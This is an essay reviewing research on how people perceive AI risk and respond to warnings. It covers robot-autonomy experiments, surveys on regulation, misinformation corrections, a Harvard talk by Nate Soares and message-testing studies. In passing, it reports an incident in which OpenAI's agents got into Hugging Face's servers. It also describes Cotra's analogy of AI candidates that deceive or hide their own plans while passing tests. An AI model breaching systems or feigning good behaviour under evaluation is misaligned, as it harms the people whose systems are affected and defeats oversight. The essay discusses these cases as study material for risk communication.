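Before chatbots were popular, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) studied autonomy with physical robots. In *Can we control it?*, they showed Americans a video of robots carrying out various tasks, presenting the robots either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow them. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots thought robots in general were a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and distinctiveness.

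They were also more opposed to robotics research, so autonomy affected something close to a policy preference, which it had not done with Corion. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a robot that can ignore orders is more alarming than an assistant that reads about the wind, and opposing research is different from supporting a global ban.

The robots in both versions had bodies, so the experiment didn't test whether a body makes a machine more frightening. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) summarises earlier findings that human-like robots, and robots that outperform people, increase perceived threat and opposition to robotics development.

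A robot's appearance and its reported ability can also combine to affect how threatening it seems. In one experiment, people watched a video of either an android, which closely resembles a person, or a more obviously mechanical humanoid robot. The android seemed more threatening than the mechanical robot if people had heard that such robots could outperform humans at physical and mental tasks, but the two seemed about equally threatening if people had heard nothing about ability. The experiment did not include a program without a body.

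An experiment by Stein and colleagues, cited by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, is more relevant to the belief that dangerous AI needs a robot body. People found a simple algorithm uncanny only when it had a human body, but they were uneasy about a complex AI with or without one. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues also cite research in which a human-like body increased people's moral concern for an AI, so a body can make a machine more sympathetic as well as more threatening.

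Surveys from the same period suggest that people find AI more frightening when it moves around among them. In a Royal Society survey reported in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017), Britons were more scared of AI in household devices and driverless cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. A wrong diagnosis can also kill, so people may have been reacting to how easily they could picture the harm. But these uses differ in many other ways, including how much control the person at risk has, so the survey can't show that the physical machine caused the fear.

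### Robots in films and in people's descriptions

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Asked how they would describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 people who answered mentioned robots. Another 42% of answers described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, which was more than the researchers had expected. Some people simply wrote "scary" or "creepy".

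Cave and colleagues argue that imagining AI as a robot could make people worry about "gun-toting killer robots" and overlook real problems such as biased algorithms. It could also make them overlook a superintelligence that acted through software and money. Both effects are plausible, but a survey of this kind can't show that picturing robots causes either.

In the same survey, 45% of respondents were concerned and only 7% were excited by the statement that "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Slightly more, 51%, were concerned that AI might replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. The statement about powerful computers didn't mention bodies, hatred or consciousness, so people evidently worried without being prompted by any of these.

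Films and books may be one reason people imagine killer robots. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which oppressed robots revolt and wipe out humanity. In *The Terminator*, an AI system becomes self-aware and starts a war against humans. Both stories give the rebels bodies, and the film also links self-awareness to aggression. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, by contrast, superintelligent AIs live alongside biological humanoids for more than 9,000 years.

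Only 14 people in the UK survey mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues considered this too few to support a conclusion. People can pick up an idea from a film without remembering where it came from, so the small number doesn't show that films had no influence. Researchers could test that influence by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or a film without robots, then asking both groups about AI a few weeks later.

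### Why fear doesn't turn directly into support for regulation

In the Corion experiments, people who saw AI as more threatening generally supported bans more. The correlation ranged from 0.45 to 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Yet autonomy raised perceived threat without clearly raising support for bans.

The simplest explanation is that the effect on fear was too small to produce a noticeable effect on policy support. If the whole correlation in the first experiment arose because fear makes people support bans, the 0.28 rise in perceived threat would increase support for bans by only about half as much, or 0.14. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues measured 0.12, but an experiment with 254 people can't reliably distinguish such a small effect from zero. By the same reasoning, the expected increase in the fourth experiment was about 0.06, and even 1,451 people were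 too few to detect it reliably.

A short description of one imaginary assistant therefore seems to change people's views on bans very little. But the experiments don't show that fear has no influence on policy.

Many people support regulation whether or not they are frightened. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. About 90% already thought there should be legal requirements for AI, so fear could do little to increase support.

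Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers to different questions depend on one another. In their model, fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained 87.7% of the variance in views on whether the European Union's planned AI rules were appropriate, but only 0.4% of the variance in support for having legal requirements at all.

Fear predicted individual opinions less well than one might assume from the 87.7% figure. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared uncontrollable AI, 48% thought the EU rules were not strict enough, but 35% thought they were appropriate. Among those who strongly disagreed, the figures were 17% and 55%. Only about 23% of respondents had heard of the rules, which means many must have judged their strictness from a general feeling about AI or about regulation.

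Opinions about the EU rules explained 32.9% of the variance in support for AI laws, more than any other answer in the model, but a large majority wanted such laws whatever their opinion. Among people who thought the EU rules were too weak, 93% wanted legal requirements of some kind, compared with 92% of those who thought the rules were appropriate and 73% of those who thought they were too strict. If fear affected support only through these opinions, about 91% of the most fearful people and 88% of the least fearful would want legal requirements. A poll with a yes-or-no question about regulation would barely detect the difference.

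The German data can't show what caused what, because each person answered only once. Fear of uncontrollable AI might make people think the rules are weak, or the fear might come from thinking the rules are weak.

People who doubted that AI would be useful were also more likely to fear losing control of it. Among those who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64% strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. Yet a machine's usefulness doesn't determine whether people can control it. Some respondents may have answered both questions according to how much they liked AI in general.

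Fear may have more influence on the kind of regulation people want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. People who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity.

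Each respondent then saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied whether a proposal aimed to protect safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. A safety aim made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. The other two features had about a quarter as large an effect.

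People who saw AI as a risk had a stronger preference for safety, but risk perception was less closely related to who they thought should write the rules or whether they wanted the rules to be international. This makes sense, since two people who are equally afraid of AI can disagree about whether to trust their own government or a foreign one.

Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment shows that a safety aim makes a proposal more popular. It can't show that fear causes the preference for safety, because they randomly assigned the proposals but not the fear. Their risk question was as general as those in most national polls, so the answers can't show which risks people had in mind.

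People's views may also depend on the precautions a company takes with a worrying AI system. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Different groups read versions of this scenario with safeguards, without safeguards or with no information about them. Which version they read explained about 12% of the variation in support for the project. In the largest Corion experiment, autonomy explained about 0.3% of the variation in perceived threat. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured different things, but a company's precautions seem to matter a good deal, even to people who have just imagined that its AI is conscious.

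## What happens when people hear arguments, messages or corrections

The Corion experiments changed how people pictured an imaginary assistant. Campaigners, teachers and journalists try to change what people think about real AI. Some want to correct a false belief, such as that a dangerous AI would need a robot body. Others want people to see the risk as bigger or smaller, or to sign a petition.

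A message can correct a mistaken belief, change how much risk people perceive or prompt them to act, and it can do one of these without the others. Someone might learn that an AI could do harm through an internet connection and still think it very unlikely that one ever will. Someone else might watch *The Terminator*, decide that the risk is enormous and write to their senator, while keeping all their mistaken beliefs about AI. It is also easier to tell whether a correction has worked, because software plainly can act without a robot, whereas nobody knows the right probability of a catastrophe.

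### Why corrections often fail

In early experiments on memory, psychologists told people a story in which volatile chemicals caused a fire, then explained that there had been no such chemicals. People accepted the correction when asked about it directly, but still blamed the chemicals when they explained the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence of misinformation. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum cites this effect to argue that preventing a false belief is often better than trying to correct it later.

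People who are told there were no chemicals still want to know what started the fire, and psychologists have found that they stop blaming the chemicals more readily when the correction supplies another cause. The popular story about superintelligence also supplies a cause, which is that the machine kills people because it hates them. Someone who hears only that machines feel no hatred may keep imagining the hatred, or may conclude that there is no danger. An explanation of how an indifferent system could do harm gives them another cause to replace the hatred.

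Baum recommends "refutational text", which explains why a belief is wrong, what is true instead and why. In a meta-analysis of science teaching, it was the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions. A refutation of the robot belief might describe how a program could hire people, then give a case in which AI agents without bodies broke into a company's servers. This takes a few minutes to read, though, and a guest on a television news programme might get only ten seconds to speak.

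Baum also warns against simply stating that a claim is false, because repeating a myth may strengthen belief in it, a result known as the backfire effect. This part of his advice has held up least well, since later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the effect. A short correction may not be enough, but it probably won't do much harm.

Another of his strategies is inoculation: warning people about a false claim before they encounter it and explaining why others spread it. Researchers are still testing this on other subjects. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) gave American voters AI-generated warnings about election misinformation, as articles or chatbot conversations. They surveyed 5,432 voters around the time they gave the warnings, shortly before the 2024 election, and 4,385 about a week after it. A follow-up survey matters for any correction because people can remember a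 claim and forget that it was false.

People may also want a false belief to be true. Baum suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense that humans are in control, and perhaps their self-worth, while some AI researchers fear that wild claims will lead to disappointment and lost funding. He therefore advises critics to affirm what their audience values before disagreeing. For example, someone could tell an admirer of technological progress that science has done much good, then explain why a particular technology might still be dangerous.

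This doesn't fit well with another of Baum's proposals, which is to make prominent people's mistakes hurt their reputations. He suggests "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI" as a possible message. Some evidence supports the general approach. In one experiment, American state legislators who got letters warning them about fact-checkers made fewer false statements afterwards. But Pinker's admirers are unlikely to feel affirmed by a slogan mocking him, and Baum warns that public criticism can damage useful relationships.

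Telling people that scientists agree about global warming makes them more likely to accept it, and Baum wants to do the same for superintelligence. He admits that experts agree on very little about it, and suggests starting with easy facts, such as the existence of projects to build AGI. Companies have since told the public about these projects in their own advertising.

His evidence comes from vaccines, climate change, politics and classrooms, so it is still unclear how well the strategies work on beliefs about advanced AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that came close to testing a correction. The researchers randomly gave AI experts one of four readings: an excerpt by Stuart Russell called "Myths and Moonshine", a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, or,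 as a baseline, an ordinary WIRED article about AI misuse. The experiment was designed to find out whether experts react differently to different arguments for AI safety. To test a correction, the researchers would have had to pick a particular mistake and check whether fewer readers made it afterwards.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be safer than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

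*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

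The average doesn't show that 54 of the 89 people chose the same answer both times, while 29 chose a higher one and six a lower one. The change depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
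| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That is possible, but only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight may have already heard the arguments. People rated their familiarity only after the event, so the talk could have affected how expert they felt.

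The Harvard audience was not typical. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers who answered a similar question gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, far below the audience's initial answers. People who choose to attend an evening event about a book with that title are probably unusually open to its argument. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

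The event also had no control group. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Some might give a different answer the second time even without a talk, and the answer options would exaggerate the change. The options were ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a move from 59% to 61% counted as a rise of 20 points. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, together with the man who had interviewed him. They acknowledge most of these problems, and the pattern among newcomers is too strong to be pure chance, but a survey of the same people a month later would have been more informative.

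Kestin and Soares think people really updated their beliefs, because those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident. But a good speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern. The survey had no question about what people had learned, so a newcomer who left with a higher estimate might have understood instrumental convergence or just found Soares impressive.

### Fear and hope

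An Oxford master's dissertation, with funding from Lightspeed Grants, had a control group, which the Harvard event lacked. It randomly divided 1,200 Americans into the control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

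The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found the article less credible than the others, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People were more likely to support regulation if they felt afraid or if they thought it would work, and the hopeful article was better at persuading readers that it would work. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

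These explanations are less secure than the main results. The author randomly assigned articles, not emotions, and the articles could have differed in other ways, such as how well they were written. The author also admits testing too many things without firm hypotheses. But the finding about regulation is plausible, since someone terrified of AI has little reason to back a new agency they think will be useless.

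Messages about harms other than extinction can also increase support for regulation. Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, reports that negative information about AI's effect on the environment did so in an online experiment. It made little difference whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist.

### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners usually want people to act, so some studies have compared how far different messages encourage action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting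 a politician.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in AI risk. The others work for the campaign agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to do badly. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to begin with everyday harms and hope that the resulting rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, also protect people from catastrophes.

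Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One weak message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," lowered the result for the whole mental health category. Better wording might also have improved the result for existential risk. Jobs did best, but the focus groups complicate that finding. People cared a great deal about their work, but they rarely thought of losing it to AI as a political matter and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

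Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the failure of existential risk messages partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty relating to something outside their experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that either explanation applies to AI.

A British trial found a similar pattern. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports that Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. Participants read about one type of harm, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded action as well as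 stated intentions. The index ranks the themes, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

Social Change Lab studies protest movements and wanted to give AI safety campaigners evidence they could use. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, the lab asked for up to $52,750. The lab's other supporters over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the craigslist Charitable Fund.

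The forum post adds that PauseAI's biggest protest drew about 300 people in London, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures. This is a poor comparison because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest. The residents were also trying to stop a particular building, and they succeeded. Even people who are worried about extinction may ignore a petition about it because they don't see what signing it would achieve.

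### More detail, or a real case

Adding detail to a warning does not necessarily make people more worried. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which publishes tools for better reasoning, asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). It recruited them through its own platform, Positly. About half saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also saw a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher among those who saw the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

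The long description of superintelligence asked people to imagine a billion machines, each smarter than any human, working together to make as much money as possible and letting nobody stop them. Even so, superintelligence ranked 13th out of 16 for concern. Misinformation ranked first, and the suffering of AI systems ranked last.

Travis M. goes a little too far in concluding that more information about the dangers doesn't meaningfully increase concern. People had already read in the one-sentence definition that a superintelligence could shape civilisation in harmful ways, so the study compared a short warning with a long one. It also averaged the effect over all 16 problems, which could have hidden a larger effect on concern about superintelligence among smaller effects on concern about cheating students and bad AI art. With about 200 people in each group, the study could also easily have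 missed a small but real difference.

A real incident may be more persuasive than either. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show which lines of a script they liked as they listened. In July, they heard that people should worry about a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

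For August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a sizable persuasive effect and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

The improvement is suggestive, but Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted that the risks sounded like Hollywood. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or name a sponsor, but it describes the search for "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so the purpose was evidently to help people who want regulation. Engagious also tested a script for the optimistic side and found its arguments weak, though optimists might have written a better one.

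The July groups also supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. In the German survey, large majorities likewise wanted legal requirements for AI regardless of their fears. A campaigner who only wants support for safety tests may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely.

### Whether existential warnings distract from present harms

Critics of these warnings often complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its present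 harms or its benefits, or to read none.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms. In the third and largest experiment, people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

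One result did look like distraction. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered people's estimates of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. In the third experiment, the estimated effect was a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance. The evidence therefore counts against a general distraction effect, though a small one on some measures remains possible.

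People can give high ratings to any number of problems, but parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and charities have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts those results with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

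Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the political version of the complaint, that concern about existential risk has displaced concern about present harms. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which showed that policymakers and the public had not ignored present harms as interest in existential risk grew. This is reasonable evidence against the complaint. But interest in everything to do with AI was growing at the time, so present harms might have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

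The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as saying that people don't automatically become less alert to today's problems when they talk about distant ones, which is a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what the researchers measured. One study seems to show that warnings about extinction work, another that they fail, and a third that extra information makes no difference.

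| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | The same people before and after a talk | Estimated probability of a catastrophe | Rose by 6.4 points |
| Oxford dissertation | Frightening article and control group | Perceived existential risk | Rose |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Existential headlines and no headlines | AI's perceived ability to cause a catastrophe | Rose slightly |
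| Travis M. | Long and short descriptions | Average concern about 16 problems | No clear change |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages with one another | Which message would most encourage action | Existential risk came last |

The first three studies found that a warning changes how people see the risk, at least a little and for a short time. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warning would do most to make people act. All their participants saw a message, so they couldn't tell whether the messages that ranked lower had any effect.

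Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 in every 1,000 people would write to a politician unprompted, 60 would after reading a message about extinction, and 120 would after reading one about jobs. A campaigner who could print only one leaflet should choose jobs, but the extinction message would still have worked, since it doubled the number of people who wrote.

The letters might not ask for the same thing, either. People worried about their jobs might want retraining or a tax on automation, which wouldn't stop a company from building a system it couldn't control. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that campaigns about everyday harms could stall at measures such as age limits on chatbots. The frightening article in the Oxford experiment won the most support for a pause, so a campaigner who wants a pause might reasonably choose a message like that even if other messages are more popular.

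These results don't contradict the evidence about corrections, because the researchers weren't trying to correct anything. A person's estimate of the risk could rise by 20 points without any of their misconceptions changing.

### Whether vivid stories improve understanding

A story can make an abstract idea easier to grasp. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an explanation of superintelligence based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's version, an eight-year-old inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates are honest, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some have plans of their own, but all can do well in an interview. Afterward, 52% of readers became at least moderately more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% became at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation.

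The analogy correctly shows that good behaviour in a test doesn't prove good intentions, but it also portrays the AI as a scheming adult with human motives. A reader could learn why testing is difficult and also come to believe that machines are greedy. Either lesson would raise concern, so Wilson's figures can't show which one people learned.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment that compared stories about a single victim of AI with stories about groups of people. The type of victim affected readers' concern only by changing how vivid they found the story. The report is inconsistent about which type was more vivid. According to a note under its chart, stories about groups were, but the text describes the result as similar to earlier findings that people respond more strongly to individuals. Vividness made people more concerned, but that doesn't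 show they understood the risks better.

The Hugging Face story is an excellent example of what software can do without a body, but after hearing it, people in the August focus groups started talking about *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This isn't surprising, since the script had mentioned Hollywood, and they may only have wanted a familiar comparison. *2001* is a reasonable one, because its computer kills without a robot body. But people who associate the incident with *The Terminator* may wrongly remember it as a machine turning on its makers.

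Researchers could separate understanding from alarm by writing two equally vivid versions of the Hugging Face story, one accurate and one in which the agents become conscious, resent their makers and break out in revenge. If both versions raised concern by the same amount, researchers could learn very little from the rise about whether people had understood the real incident. They could then ask each group whether an AI with no feelings could have done the same thing. Before the study ended, they would need to correct the false version for the people who had read it, preferably by explaining what the agents had been trying to do.
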